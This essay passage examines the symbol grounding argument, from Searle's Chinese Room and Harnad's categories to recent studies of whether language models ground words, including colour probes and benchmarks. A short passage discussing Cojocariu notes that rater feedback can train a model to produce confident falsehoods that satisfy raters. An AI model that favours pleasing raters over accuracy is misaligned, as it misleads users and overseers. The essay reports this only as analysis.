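5. The only candidate is sensorimotor experience, which is what a system gets from its own sensors and its own actions on the world.

The dispute is about whether a machine's tokens mean anything to the machine itself, not whether people can read meanings into them, as they do with the words in a book. Premise 1 is part of the definition of a symbol system, so critics have focused on the other premises.

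### The Chinese Room and the Chinese dictionary

The usual support for premise 2 is a thought experiment. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) discussed programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story does not mention whether he ate the hamburger, but such a program could answer "no" when asked, because its programmers had given it a description of what normally happens in restaurants.

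Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to send out in response to which others, and he identifies the characters only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the people outside are sending him stories and questions, and he is sending back answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He has done everything a computer running the rules as a program would do, without understanding any of the Chinese, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

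Searle's Chinese room argument relies on an intuition about understanding, but a version of it doesn't. Suppose Searle is shown a hamburger and a bowl of soup and asked, in Chinese, which the man in the story ordered. His rules link characters only to other characters, so he cannot pick out the hamburger, however well he answers questions about it. This is a failure to do something, and belongs to what Müller calls the easy problem of meaning.

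Harnad's example of the Chinese dictionary supports premise 3. Someone learning Chinese as a second language from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary would find that every definition leads to more characters to look up. Harnad considers this difficult but perhaps not hopeless, because people have deciphered ancient languages and secret codes from the writing alone. They could do so because they already had a first language and knew about the world. He thinks it would be impossible to learn Chinese from the dictionary as a first language, which is closer to the position of a purely symbolic machine.

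Together, the two examples support premise 4, because if form does not fix meaning and dictionary definitions lead only to other definitions, something else must fix meaning. Neither example supports premise 5, and Searle rejected the idea that sensors and motors would help.

### From icons to zebras

Harnad also proposed how symbols could get their meaning from something other than more symbols. His scheme starts with two kinds of representation that are not symbols. The first, an iconic representation, is a copy that preserves the shape of what reaches the senses, such as the image of a horse on the retina. A system could judge how alike two things are by laying one icon over the other and measuring the mismatch. But icons can't identify a horse, because there are too many horse icons and they blend into those of mules and donkeys.

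To identify something, a system therefore needs a categorical representation, which is an icon filtered down to the features that reliably separate members of a category from things they might be confused with. Evolution may have supplied a few of these filters, but Harnad thinks people learn most of them. The system then gives each category an arbitrary name. These names are its elementary symbols, and it can combine them to describe new categories.

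Harnad's example is the zebra. Suppose a robot has learned to recognise horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra. If it is given the string "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes", it can apply the word correctly to the first zebra it meets, because the features it uses to recognise horses and stripes are both present. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from the other two words. A kitchen robot could learn "travel mug" in the same way from "mug" and "lid".

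Philosophers object that a zebra is not a striped horse, and that a horse with painted stripes is still a horse. Harnad replies that categories are approximate and that a robot would revise them when they led to mistakes. In a footnote he makes a larger concession, that the robot also needs words such as "and", "some" and "all", which he thinks would probably have to be innate. Sensing would then ground the robot's names for things, but probably not the words it uses to combine them.

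Harnad himself points out that the scheme includes no mechanism for finding the features that make a category recognisable. He suggests neural networks for this, and reports a small experiment he carried out with Stephen Hanson and Joseph Lubin. They first trained networks only to reproduce their input, which was eight lines of increasing length coded as patterns of numbers. Then they trained them to call the four shorter lines "short" and the four longer ones "long". After this, the networks' internal patterns for two short lines were closer together than before, and the patterns for a short line and a long one were further apart. This happened with all six ways of coding the lines.

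This shows how learning a category can reshape a system's representations so that the category's boundary is easier to draw. People show a similar effect with colours, seeing two shades as more different when they belong to different named colours. But the networks had no sensors, and the researchers supplied both the categories and the correct answers. The experiment did not show how a machine could find a category that nobody had defined for it.

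### Meaning as a role in the whole system

One could reject premise 2 by arguing that a token gets its meaning from its role in the whole system. On this view, "hamburger" means hamburger because it leads the system to "food" and "restaurant" but not to "furniture". The idea comes from functionalism, which defines mental states by their causes and effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, functionalism was Searle's wider target.

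A symbol's role in reasoning does matter to its meaning. Johnston and Williams, in *A formal framework for the symbol grounding problem*, point out that a program that sometimes proves things directly and sometimes by contradiction may use the same token for a concept and for its negation. Someone who looked only at the token could not tell which it meant, but could tell from how the program used it in reasoning.

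Searle discusses a related objection, the systems reply, according to which the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system, including the rules and the scraps of paper, does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Searle adds that if the right input, program and output were enough for understanding, we would have to say that a stomach understands, since it can also be described as processing information.

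Neither side's argument is decisive. A person is unaware of many processes in his own head, so the man's failure to understand Chinese does not prove that nothing in him understands it. Searle's description of how the man's two languages differ is more useful than his argument about memorising. Searle says the part of the man that handles English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only that one squiggle follows another.

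A defender of the theory of roles can respond to this difference in two ways. If a token's role consists only of its links to other tokens, the memorised system still can't pick out the hamburger on the plate. As Harnad stresses, such links may greatly narrow down the possible meanings, but someone outside the system has to work out which things in the world fit the pattern. If the role also includes what makes the system produce the token in the presence of hamburgers, the system can pick one out. But this link between hamburgers and the token is not a symbol, so a defender who chooses this option has accepted premise 4.

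### Connected "in the right way"

Causal theories of reference explain how a word can refer to something without a definition. On the philosopher Saul Kripke's account, a name refers to a person because somebody once gave that person the name and others passed it on. People today can talk about Aristotle, even if they have false beliefs about him, because a chain of speakers connects their use of his name to him.

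The philosopher Jerry Fodor applied a similar thought to the mind. According to Harnad, Fodor replied that symbols get their meaning when the symbol system is connected to the world "in the right way". Many defenders of symbolic architectures then treated the mind's symbolic part as a separate module that needs only cameras and motors attached to it. This is close to the defence of Soar that assigns perception to another component.

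Harnad answers that making the right connection is nearly the whole problem of cognition. If every entry in the Chinese dictionary already had the right connection to the world, hardly anyone would need the definitions. The work on Soar partly supports him. The tabletop robot could reason with its token for orange as soon as it had one, but engineers had to design the measurements and the classifier that connected the token to orange blocks.

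Fodor's reply challenges the step from premise 4 to premise 5. A chain that passes through other speakers is a causal connection too, and the person at the end of it need never have met Aristotle. The reply does not refute premise 4, because a causal connection is not a symbol, and Harnad describes the links between the representations he proposes and their objects as purely causal.

A causal theory also has to specify which causes determine what a symbol stands for. Johnston and Williams note that one could solve the grounding problem "on a technicality" by saying that a symbol stands for whatever situations make the system produce it. Under that rule, the kitchen robot could never apply a symbol wrongly, but the fifth condition for acquiring a symbol requires that it be able to make such mistakes.

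### Searle's robot

Searle's argument does not support premise 5. Some of his critics proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Searle replied that he could still be the one following the rules. Some of the Chinese characters he received would come from the camera, and some of those he sent out would move the robot's limbs. Since he would not know this, he would understand no more than before.

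Harnad responds that Searle starts his story too late, because the camera has already turned light into signals by the time the characters reach him. Searle can carry out a program by hand, but he cannot do the work of a light sensor without being one. If he does that work with his own eyes, he sees. Harnad agrees with Searle that attaching a camera to a finished symbol system would be trivial, but he wants the sensors and filters to be part of the mind and to constrain how its symbols combine.

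Adding sensors protects a robot from Searle's argument less than it seems to, because in most robots nearly everything after the camera is computation, including the neural networks. Harnad allows that networks may be as open to the argument as symbolic programs are. Sensors still help a system apply words to things. With suitable rules, Searle's robot would point to a hamburger when asked in Chinese, even though the man inside it would not know what he had done. The example therefore counts only against the stronger claim that sensors are enough for the experience of understanding.

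### Abstract words

Words like "truth" and "goodness" have long been a problem for theories that build thought out of sense experience, since good things have no look or sound in common. Harnad argues that failing to think of a common feature is poor evidence that none exists, because people have little insight into how they sort things. He also argues that if people reliably agree on what counts as a game, something must be guiding them.

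His other answer is that abstract words can be grounded through definitions. His example is the "peekaboo unicorn", a horse with a horn that vanishes without a trace whenever anyone looks at it or points an instrument at it. Nobody could ever detect one, yet the phrase makes sense because each word in it does. Similarly, in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) note that an English speaker can learn the German word "Schadenfreude" from the phrase "glee at another's misfortune". They suggest that people learn "glee" from examples of gleeful people, while "misfortune" may rest on further definitions.

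Harnad's unicorn example shows convincingly that a word can be grounded even if it applies to nothing the system could sense. It gives less support to the claim that "goodness" can be grounded. Harnad leaves defining goodness in terms of things people can sense as an exercise for the reader. His claim that such a definition exists is a reasonable programme for research, but it isn't evidence that one does.

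### What people born blind know about colour

People who have been blind from birth know a good deal about what words for visible properties mean, which they could not if each such word got its meaning from sight. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* cites a study by Marina Bedny and colleagues in which blind and sighted adults gave almost identical judgements of how similar various words were in meaning, including "sparkle" and "glimpse". Blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle, according to *Consensus Paper*, a joint review by researchers who study abstract concepts.

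Blind people even share some of the odder associations of sighted people. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who lost their sight early also think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. Such differences in degree are typical. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which both blind and sighted people ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows in size, but only the sighted people ranked bears above cows. In another study, most of the blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately, but they did not use colour when sorting them into groups. Judgements about birds seem to differ most. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that blind and sighted people agreed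 less about which birds are alike than about which places or mammals are.

So people can learn a lot about a visible property without seeing it, though they miss some of the detail. This refutes the idea that every word for something visible must be grounded in its own visual experience. It doesn't refute premise 5, because blind people have touch, hearing and movement, and they learned the words from speakers who could see. Kripke's chain of speakers offers a natural explanation of how "red" refers to red when blind people use it.

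A person born blind cannot recognise red things with their own senses, so "red" would fail the recognition condition, one of the five for acquiring a symbol. Yet the person uses the word sensibly, even when nothing red is present. The condition is a fair requirement for a robot that has to find red things, but it is stricter than necessary for a word to have meaning.

### Barsalou, and whether acting is needed

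In 1999 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou took a more radical view than Harnad. He called the usual symbols amodal, meaning that they belong to no particular sense, and proposed replacing them with perceptual symbol systems. In his theory, attention picks out parts of an experience, memory stores them, and thinking about something partly re-enacts the experience, so that thinking of a mug involves faintly simulating seeing and holding one. Harnad kept arbitrary names and connected them to perception, whereas Barsalou built the symbols themselves out of perception, so they lack the arbitrary form that symbols have in Harnad's definition.

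Taniguchi and colleagues note that Barsalou presented his idea as a competitive and perhaps superior theory of knowledge. The evidence for it is mixed. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* reports that language about actions activates brain areas that control movement, and language about colour activates visual areas. But most of this evidence is correlational, and the activity might be a by-product of understanding. Blindness from birth is a better test because it removes visual experience altogether. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that blind people's knowledge of objects and events strongly resembles that of sighted people. This is hard to reconcile with the view that visual simulation is necessary, but easier to reconcile with the weaker view that people use simulation for detail when they have the relevant experience.

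Whether a machine needs to act as well as sense depends on the category. Harnad's icons and filters are all sensory, and his networks learned "short" and "long" without acting, though they had a teacher to correct them. When there is no teacher, acting provides the corrections. For example, an animal that eats the wrong mushroom learns from the effects that it made a mistake. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues define categorising as doing the right thing with the right kind of thing, which might be eating it, avoiding it or naming it.

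Some categories also depend on action for their content. The tabletop robot in Michigan could not learn "heavy" from its camera, and a robot that never lifted anything could not learn it either. Acting is therefore necessary for some symbols and useful for many, but premise 5 would be false if it required action for every symbol.

### How many words need direct grounding

Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used four English dictionaries to work out how few words people would have to learn in some other way before they could learn the rest from definitions. They treated each dictionary as a network, with an arrow from every word to each word it helps define, and left out function words such as "not" and "if".

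A miniature dictionary shows how the method works. Suppose it has these five entries:

- large: not small
- small: not large
- vessel: anything like a cup
- cup: a small vessel
- mug: a large cup

"Mug" does not help define any other word, so it can be removed. The remaining four words make up what the researchers call the kernel. They form two loops, because "large" and "small" define each other, and "cup" and "vessel" depend on each other. A person who knows no word in a loop cannot work out any of its words from the definitions. The smallest sufficient set therefore contains one word from each loop, such as "small" and "cup". From these the reader can work out "large", then "vessel" and "mug". Three other pairs would also work.

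In general, a set of words is sufficient if it contains at least one word from every loop. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) proved this and showed that finding the smallest such set is a known problem in the theory of networks. The problem is very hard for large networks. The researchers found exact answers for the two smaller dictionaries, and nearly exact ones for the two larger after several days of computing:

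| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Smallest set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The smallest set is between 1.3 and 1.5 per cent of each dictionary. Each dictionary has a vast number of sets of that size, so no particular list of words is essential. This would help to explain how blind and sighted people learn the same language, since they could start from different words.

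The numbers depend on simplifications. The researchers used only the first meaning of each word and ignored word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would have counted as the same definition. Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025), in *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions*, tried to avoid these simplifications in a study of eight dictionaries. They used software to translate each definition into a diagram of its meaning, in which different senses of a word can have different labels. The software failed on many definitions, so they often had to use the first meaning anyway. The resulting networks had larger kernels, which suggests that the original counts may be too low, but they did not calculate new smallest sets.

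Both studies also found that people learn the central words in a dictionary young, but these words are not mainly names for visible things. In the 2014 study, the large group of interlinked words at the centre was less concrete than the small groups around it, and Goulet and colleagues found that words became more abstract as they reduced their diagrams. One might expect to find words such as "large" and "small" there. Such words can't get their meaning simply from someone pointing to an object and naming it.

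The dictionary studies measure how much grounding could pass through definitions if a few hundred words already had meaning. They do not test premise 5, because the calculation would be the same however those words got their meaning. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues expect people to learn from both direct experience and description throughout life, rather than learning a minimal set of words and then reading definitions. They insist only that the first words have to come from experience.

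### Toil and theft

Cangelosi and Harnad (2000), in *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft Over Sensorimotor Toil*, tested whether learning from descriptions is worth having. They call learning by trial and error "sensorimotor toil" and learning from what others say "symbolic theft". Their simulated creatures searched for mushrooms on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Each grid held 40 mushrooms of four kinds:

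- Those with black spots were good to eat.
- Those with a dark stalk were poisonous to inhale, and the creature had to mark the spot by digging.
- Those with both features called for eating, marking and coming back later, because more would grow there.
- Those with neither were to be left alone.

The creatures also had to learn to ignore three irrelevant features of the mushrooms. A small neural network controlled each creature. In every generation, the 20 most successful of the 100 creatures each had five offspring, whose networks started with small random changes. Offspring did not inherit what their parents had learned.

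For 200 generations, the creatures learned by toil when to eat and when to mark, and to make a distinct call for each. Then they had to learn when to return. The toilers learned this from the features of the mushrooms, as before. The thieves learned it from other creatures' calls, without receiving the features. Across ten runs, the best thieves returned correctly to an average of 54.7 mushrooms, against 44.1 for the best toilers. When a population started with 50 of each, the thieves replaced all the toilers in fewer than ten generations.

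The size of the thieves' advantage is partly due to the simulation's design. The calls identified the kind of mushroom perfectly, whereas the toilers had to pick out two useful features from five. The program also corrected the thieves' behaviour during training, just as it corrected the toilers', so the thieves weren't learning from description alone. Cangelosi and Harnad describe the simulation as a toy world and ask whether its results would hold at a human scale. Still, it shows why a species that could learn categories from others would have an advantage over one that could not.

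Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad tested the zebra example more closely, using networks that first learned simple categories directly and then learned higher ones, such as "symmetric", from combinations of the names. The changes in the networks' internal patterns that came with the simple categories carried over to the new ones. In *Symbol Grounding and the Origin of Language*, Harnad (2002) argues that some symbols must still be grounded first in categories learned by trial and error, or there would be nothing to combine.

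### The version that survives

The argument is defensible only as a claim about a few of a system's symbols. These need a connection to things that is not itself a symbol, and it must be possible to apply them wrongly. The rest can get their meaning through descriptions. No particular sense is required, and no particular word has to be grounded directly.

A robot that has to recognise mugs must make this connection through its own sensors, and usually through its own actions as well. Premise 5 holds for this case, because the robot has no other way to identify the object in front of it as a mug. It is weaker as a claim about meaning in general. Harnad reaches "the only candidate" by elimination, but he did not rule out enough alternatives. Other speakers can supply part of the connection, as they do for blind people's knowledge of colour, and the logical words may have to be present from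 the start.

Blind people depend on others to ground some of their words but ground many more through their own senses, so their case can't settle whether a system could depend on others to ground every word it uses. Language models are the nearest thing to such a system. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, still denies that they have any direct grounding, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes researchers as "deeply divided" over whether the models understand what they read and write.

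## Language models as a test of the grounding argument

Language models fit neither the symbolic nor the behaviour-based tradition. Nobody defines their words by hand, as Shakey's team did with inroom, and they learn mostly from text, without the body that Brooks thought essential. Like symbolic systems, though, they depend on symbols that people invented. Serov points out that the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, is useless without a basic set of symbols.

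A model first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that works like coordinates. From the vectors for a passage, it calculates a probability for every token that might come next. If the passage is "She drank her tea from a" and the next word in the training text is "mug", the training program adjusts the network's connection strengths to make "mug" slightly more probable there and everything else slightly less. After a vast number of these adjustments, tokens that occur in similar contexts have nearby vectors, so "mug" ends up close to "cup". Developers then usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers.

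In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière note that these vectors are not arbitrary in the way Soar's symbols are, because the patterns of language shape them. But a text-only model relates its vectors only to one another, so Harnad's question about symbols applies to them too. Such a model also provides a test case that blind people could not, because it gets all its words from others.

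### The octopus and the dictionary

The best-known argument that text cannot supply meaning is a 2020 thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, which Coelho Mollo and Millière retell. Two English speakers live on neighbouring desert islands and exchange messages by underwater telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. Then it cuts the cable and answers both people itself, without knowing that the signals stand for anything. Bender and Koller defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and argued that nobody could recover those intentions from the signals alone.

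Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to fail to answer convincingly when somebody asked about a concrete thing it had never seen, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so the prediction about behaviour has failed. The claim about meaning could still be right, but the people on the islands could no longer test it by sending messages.

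Harnad reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he takes his point that some words need direct grounding and applies it to blind people. In his view, they understand what sighted people tell them through words they have grounded in their own experience. A text-only model has no such words to start from. Harnad thinks no later version will overcome this limitation while it only produces words, though a language model that was also an independent robot "would have a shot at it".

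He therefore distinguishes two forms of the Turing Test, in which a machine has to be indistinguishable from a person. The verbal form tests only conversation, while the robotic form also requires the machine to recognise and handle the things it talks about. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad admits that the verbal abilities of language models surprised everyone and that nobody understands how they do so much without direct grounding. He suspects that language used on such a scale contains constraints that help.

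Harnad's example of the Chinese dictionary now needs qualifying, because a model trained on a great deal of Chinese text learns to converse in Chinese. Unlike a dictionary, that text includes stories, arguments and instructions as well as definitions. Text is enough if learning Chinese means using it competently, but not if it also means being able to pick out the hamburger on a tray, because a text-only model gets no sensory input from the tray.

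### Meaning as relations between concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, and they reject the demand that it be linked to things in the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* illustrates their view with words like "justice", "prime number" and "quark", which nobody grounds directly in perception. People understand these words through their connections with other ideas, and a model can learn those connections from text.

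This is a version of the theory that a token gets its meaning from its role in the whole system. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the familiar objection that any number of networks of concepts could be coherent, so something has to determine which one fits our world. For example, if a writer swapped "left" and "right" throughout a long text, along with everything that depends on them, the relations between the words would stay the same. Only somebody who could check the words against a real scene would notice the change.

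A defender can answer that a language model's network fits our world because people who live in that world wrote the text. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), if a model's words refer to things at all, they do so because people's habits of referring have left traces in the relations between words, which training turns into stable relations between numbers. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen compare this with how people talk about the mathematician Peano or a distant galaxy. Few speakers have had contact with either, but they belong to a community whose use of the names goes back to people who had. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model trained on that community's writing may inherit reference in the same way.

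On Kripke's account, a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person it came from. It is unclear whether anything in a language model counts as such an intention, and so whether the names it uses refer to things through the chain of speakers. Researchers also disagree on the broader issue. In a 2022 survey of people who work on language processing, about half accepted that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

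### Grounding through training and feedback

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a language model's vectors can refer to things without a body. They rely on two conditions from philosophical theories of representation. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, as smoke does about fire, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carried that information. Selection matters because it makes error possible. Some brain cells have the function of detecting edges, so a cell that responds when there is no edge misrepresents what is there, whereas smoke has no such function and cannot misrepresent fire.

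They argue that language models can meet both conditions. Text carries information about the world because people who perceive and act in the world wrote it. As for selection, developers train models to give accurate answers, and accuracy depends on how things are. If an internal state helps a model to answer correctly that Paris is the capital of France, further training will tend to preserve it, so the state acquires the function of tracking that fact. More tentatively, they suggest that prediction alone is sometimes enough. Networks trained only to predict the moves of a board game have developed internal states that record where the pieces are, and these states affect the networks' predictions.

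On this account, senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, which contradicts the fifth premise of the grounding argument. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that they are not sufficient by imagining an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth. Engineers fit it to millions of people and train a model to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The model would associate "mug" with how mugs look and feel, but it would still learn from other people's contact with mugs. They conclude that connecting words with sensory data is different from connecting them with things.

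Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that the theory does not transfer from animals to language models. Philosophers developed it for creatures like the frog, which goes hungry if its fly detector responds to shadows. A model succeeds when it pleases a human rater, so Cojocariu holds that the model gets its connection to the world from the rater. The objection is strongest where raters are wrong. If they reward a confident falsehood, training preserves whatever produced it, and the state responsible has the function of satisfying raters. But developers also reward models for results that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests, without relying on a rater's opinion. This reply applies better to code and proofs than to physical objects such as mugs.

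When Coelho Mollo and Millière summarised the published paper on a philosophy blog in 2026, a reader asked how a language model differs from an industrial controller, whose settings engineers also tune for successful behaviour. The account seems to imply that even the metal strip in a thermostat is about temperature in some minimal way, since its makers chose it for that purpose. This is not necessarily a problem for the account, but it shows that referential grounding, as they define it, requires so little that a thermostat could have it without having a symbol.

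### Inheritance without possession

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accept that the models benefit from human grounding but deny that they have grounding of their own. Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo had earlier proposed the zero semantical commitment condition, which also concerns where meanings come from. The 2025 argument uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that represents processes as arrows between collections of things.

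One chain of arrows runs from a person with a question, through reliable written sources, to a set of statements about the world. Another runs from the same person through a prompt and a model's output to a second set of statements. If h is the person's situation, the model has succeeded when:

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

This means that the model only gives the person statements that a well-informed person could have got from the sources. If the model says that the capital of France is Lyon, its statement is outside the human set, and Floridi and his co-authors call it a hallucination.

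The diagram has one more arrow, for experience, which runs directly from the person to the world. The model's route has no such arrow, and the reader's interpretation turns its output into statements. The model uses the patterns that grounded writers left in their texts, but "inheritance is not possession". They conclude that language models get round the symbol grounding problem without solving it.

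Floridi and colleagues largely agree with Coelho Mollo and Millière on the facts. Both groups accept that a text-only model is connected to Paris through people who wrote about Paris. They disagree over whether a connection that depends entirely on other people can belong to the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities through long, indirect chains, though they admit that no person depends completely on such chains.

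Floridi and his co-authors extend their verdict to models that take images and to current robots, because a photograph or a sensor reading is still a representation. This seems too strong, since the human eye also sends the brain signals rather than the objects themselves. They answer that people have experience and machines only process data. If that is the decisive difference, the argument is now about what Müller calls the hard problem of meaning, which better sensors could never settle.

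### Colour without eyes

The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick considers this an empirical question, because experiments can show whether the representations inside models have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. Colour is a convenient test because scientists have measured how alike colours look to people. The CIELAB coordinate system places colours so that the distance between two of them roughly matches how different they look. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) notes that Abdou and colleagues found aspects of this geometry in text-only models.

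Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2022 experiment in which Roma Patel and Pavlick tested GPT-3, a model trained only on text. Patel and Pavlick gave it some colour names with the matching numerical codes for red, green and blue light, then asked for the codes of other names. It did well, although its training data may have included lists of such codes. They also made small grids out of text characters, in which the position of one special character illustrated words like "left" or "north". After a few examples, GPT-3 could use related words correctly, even in grids that the researchers had rotated. This bears on the problem of swapping "left" and "right", because the model had already learned the relations between the words and needed only a few examples to match them to the correct directions.

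Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, measured the match with CIELAB in five text-only models and one that also takes images. They gave the models human-written colour descriptions, such as "dark green", and recorded the vectors at each layer, or stage of processing. For each layer, they compared how similar the vectors for each pair of descriptions were with how similar the two colours look. A score of 1 would mean that the two patterns of similarity matched, and 0 that they were unrelated.

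The match was weak on samples of 122 English descriptions, where the best layers of the text-only models scored between 0.20 and 0.26 and the last layers between 0.08 and 0.17. The best scores for descriptions containing a basic colour word, such as "bright red", were three to four times as high as those for descriptions without one, such as "dull teal". The vectors for one language matched those for another much better, scoring between 0.56 and 0.71 at the start and between 0.29 and 0.56 at the end. Loyola and colleagues infer that the models had learned more about how languages name colours than about how colours look.

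They also trained a simple classifier to sort the descriptions into warm and cool colours using one model's vectors, and it was right 96.7 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of perception, because a system can sort "bright red" from "light blue" by knowing the words. The link between the geometry and such abilities was also weak. Of the 120 correlations they tested, 15 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about six at the usual threshold. The models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, so larger ones might do better.

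Visual training seems to help. *Beyond Color Geometry* compares sixteen networks with human judgements of colour similarity and reports the closest match for CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. Text seems to provide an outline of colour space, much as conversation does for people born blind, and images add detail.

### Tracing a word to its scene

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked for where in a model a word connects with the scene it describes. They used separate tokens for a thing in the surroundings and for the word people use to talk about it, so a model could not link the two just because they were the same token. They then measured surprisal, which is high when a model gives a word a low probability.

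When the scene contained the matching thing, the surprisal of the word fell by more than the words' tendency to occur together would explain. Wu and colleagues traced the effect to the middle layers' attention heads, components that collect information from earlier tokens. Some of these heads gathered information about the scene and passed it to the point where the model predicts the next word. When they disabled some of these heads, surprisal rose, so the heads helped cause the effect. The effect appeared in transformers and the newer state-space models, but not in an older kind of network that reads text in one direction and keeps a running summary.

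The experiment shows that training on prediction alone can produce a mechanism for using a scene to choose a word. Whether that mechanism counts as grounding depends on what the scene is. In the text version, the scene was more tokens supplied by the researchers, so the model linked one kind of token to another. In the image version, the model responded to data from outside language, which is closer to what Harnad asks for. Floridi and his co-authors discount this too, arguing that an image file is another human-made representation.

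### Steaming mugs and unfamiliar games

Most leading models now take images, so tests can show how well they recognise what their words stand for. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts, but on average they got only 86 per cent of questions right every time when given four attempts at each of four versions.

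Errors of visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. The figure does not mean that models usually fail to see what is in a picture, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong, and 58 per cent of the questions included images. It also depends on another language model's classification of the causes, though a second model agreed with it in 84 per cent of cases.

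Extra reasoning helped little with perception. When the model Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its consistency score fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3.1 on visual ones. A Soar agent has a similar difficulty when its symbols leave out a block's weight, because longer reasoning cannot recover a detail that perception did not supply. In another 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the models overlooked what the question had changed and gave the solution to a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise.

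These results measure how reliably models apply categories they already have. Mugs, steam and arrows have names, and people had described them many times in the models' training data, so the test gives no direct evidence about whether a model can form a category that nobody has described to it.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer. It is a set of small games on coloured grids with no instructions, so a player has to act to find out what the controls do, which shapes matter and how to win. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results verified by ARC Prize and quoted that November by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*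 (2026).

A model that wins such a game has probably worked out something like "the shape that opens the barrier" from the effects of its own moves, without being told that this kind of shape existed. It also has to recognise the shape when it appears again. This is strong evidence that models can find useful categories in unfamiliar input. We cannot tell from the scores how new the categories are, because a model may have recognised a shape as a key from the many games people have written about. The grid is also already divided into cells with definite colours, which is the work that Brooks thought researchers kept doing for their machines. The gap between the two setups suggests that some of the ability depends on software that people built around the model.

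### Inheriting and acquiring

Here, a system inherits a symbol when it takes over a token and its relations to other tokens from people who already use it. To acquire the symbol, the system must also learn the category, so that it can recognise new members for itself. A text-only model that has inherited "mug" can explain what mugs are for and plan a tea party, but it cannot tell whether an object in the sink is a mug.

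| Condition | "Mug" in a text-only model | "Mug" in a model that takes images | A kind of shape in an unfamiliar game |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Yes, but taken over from people | Yes, but taken over from people | Probably, though it may resemble known things |
| Recognisable | No | Yes, with some errors | Yes, on the grid |
| Usable in absence | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the model keeps a record of it |
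| Combinable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effective | Yes, in conversation | Yes, including about pictures | Yes, in the game |

"Mug" counts as new only if we take the system to be the network before training, when it had no categories. If the system is the finished model that a company releases, "mug" was there from the start, as inroom was in Shakey. On the first reading, a model trained on images and text acquired "mug" much as a child learns it from other people. This meets the five conditions but not Steels's stricter standard, because people had already formed the category and labelled it in the captions.

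A trained model can still acquire new names. If a user describes some mugs and proposes to call them K7, the model can use K7 in new sentences, but the name's meaning is a combination of old words, like Harnad's zebra. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) raises a harder case for those who think that models, like libraries, only pass on what people have written. A model can produce a new name that refers to something. If a user describes a stray cat and the model calls it Biscuit, no person gave the cat that name. But the user's description connects the name to the cat, and a model without a camera could not recognise Biscuit from the description alone.

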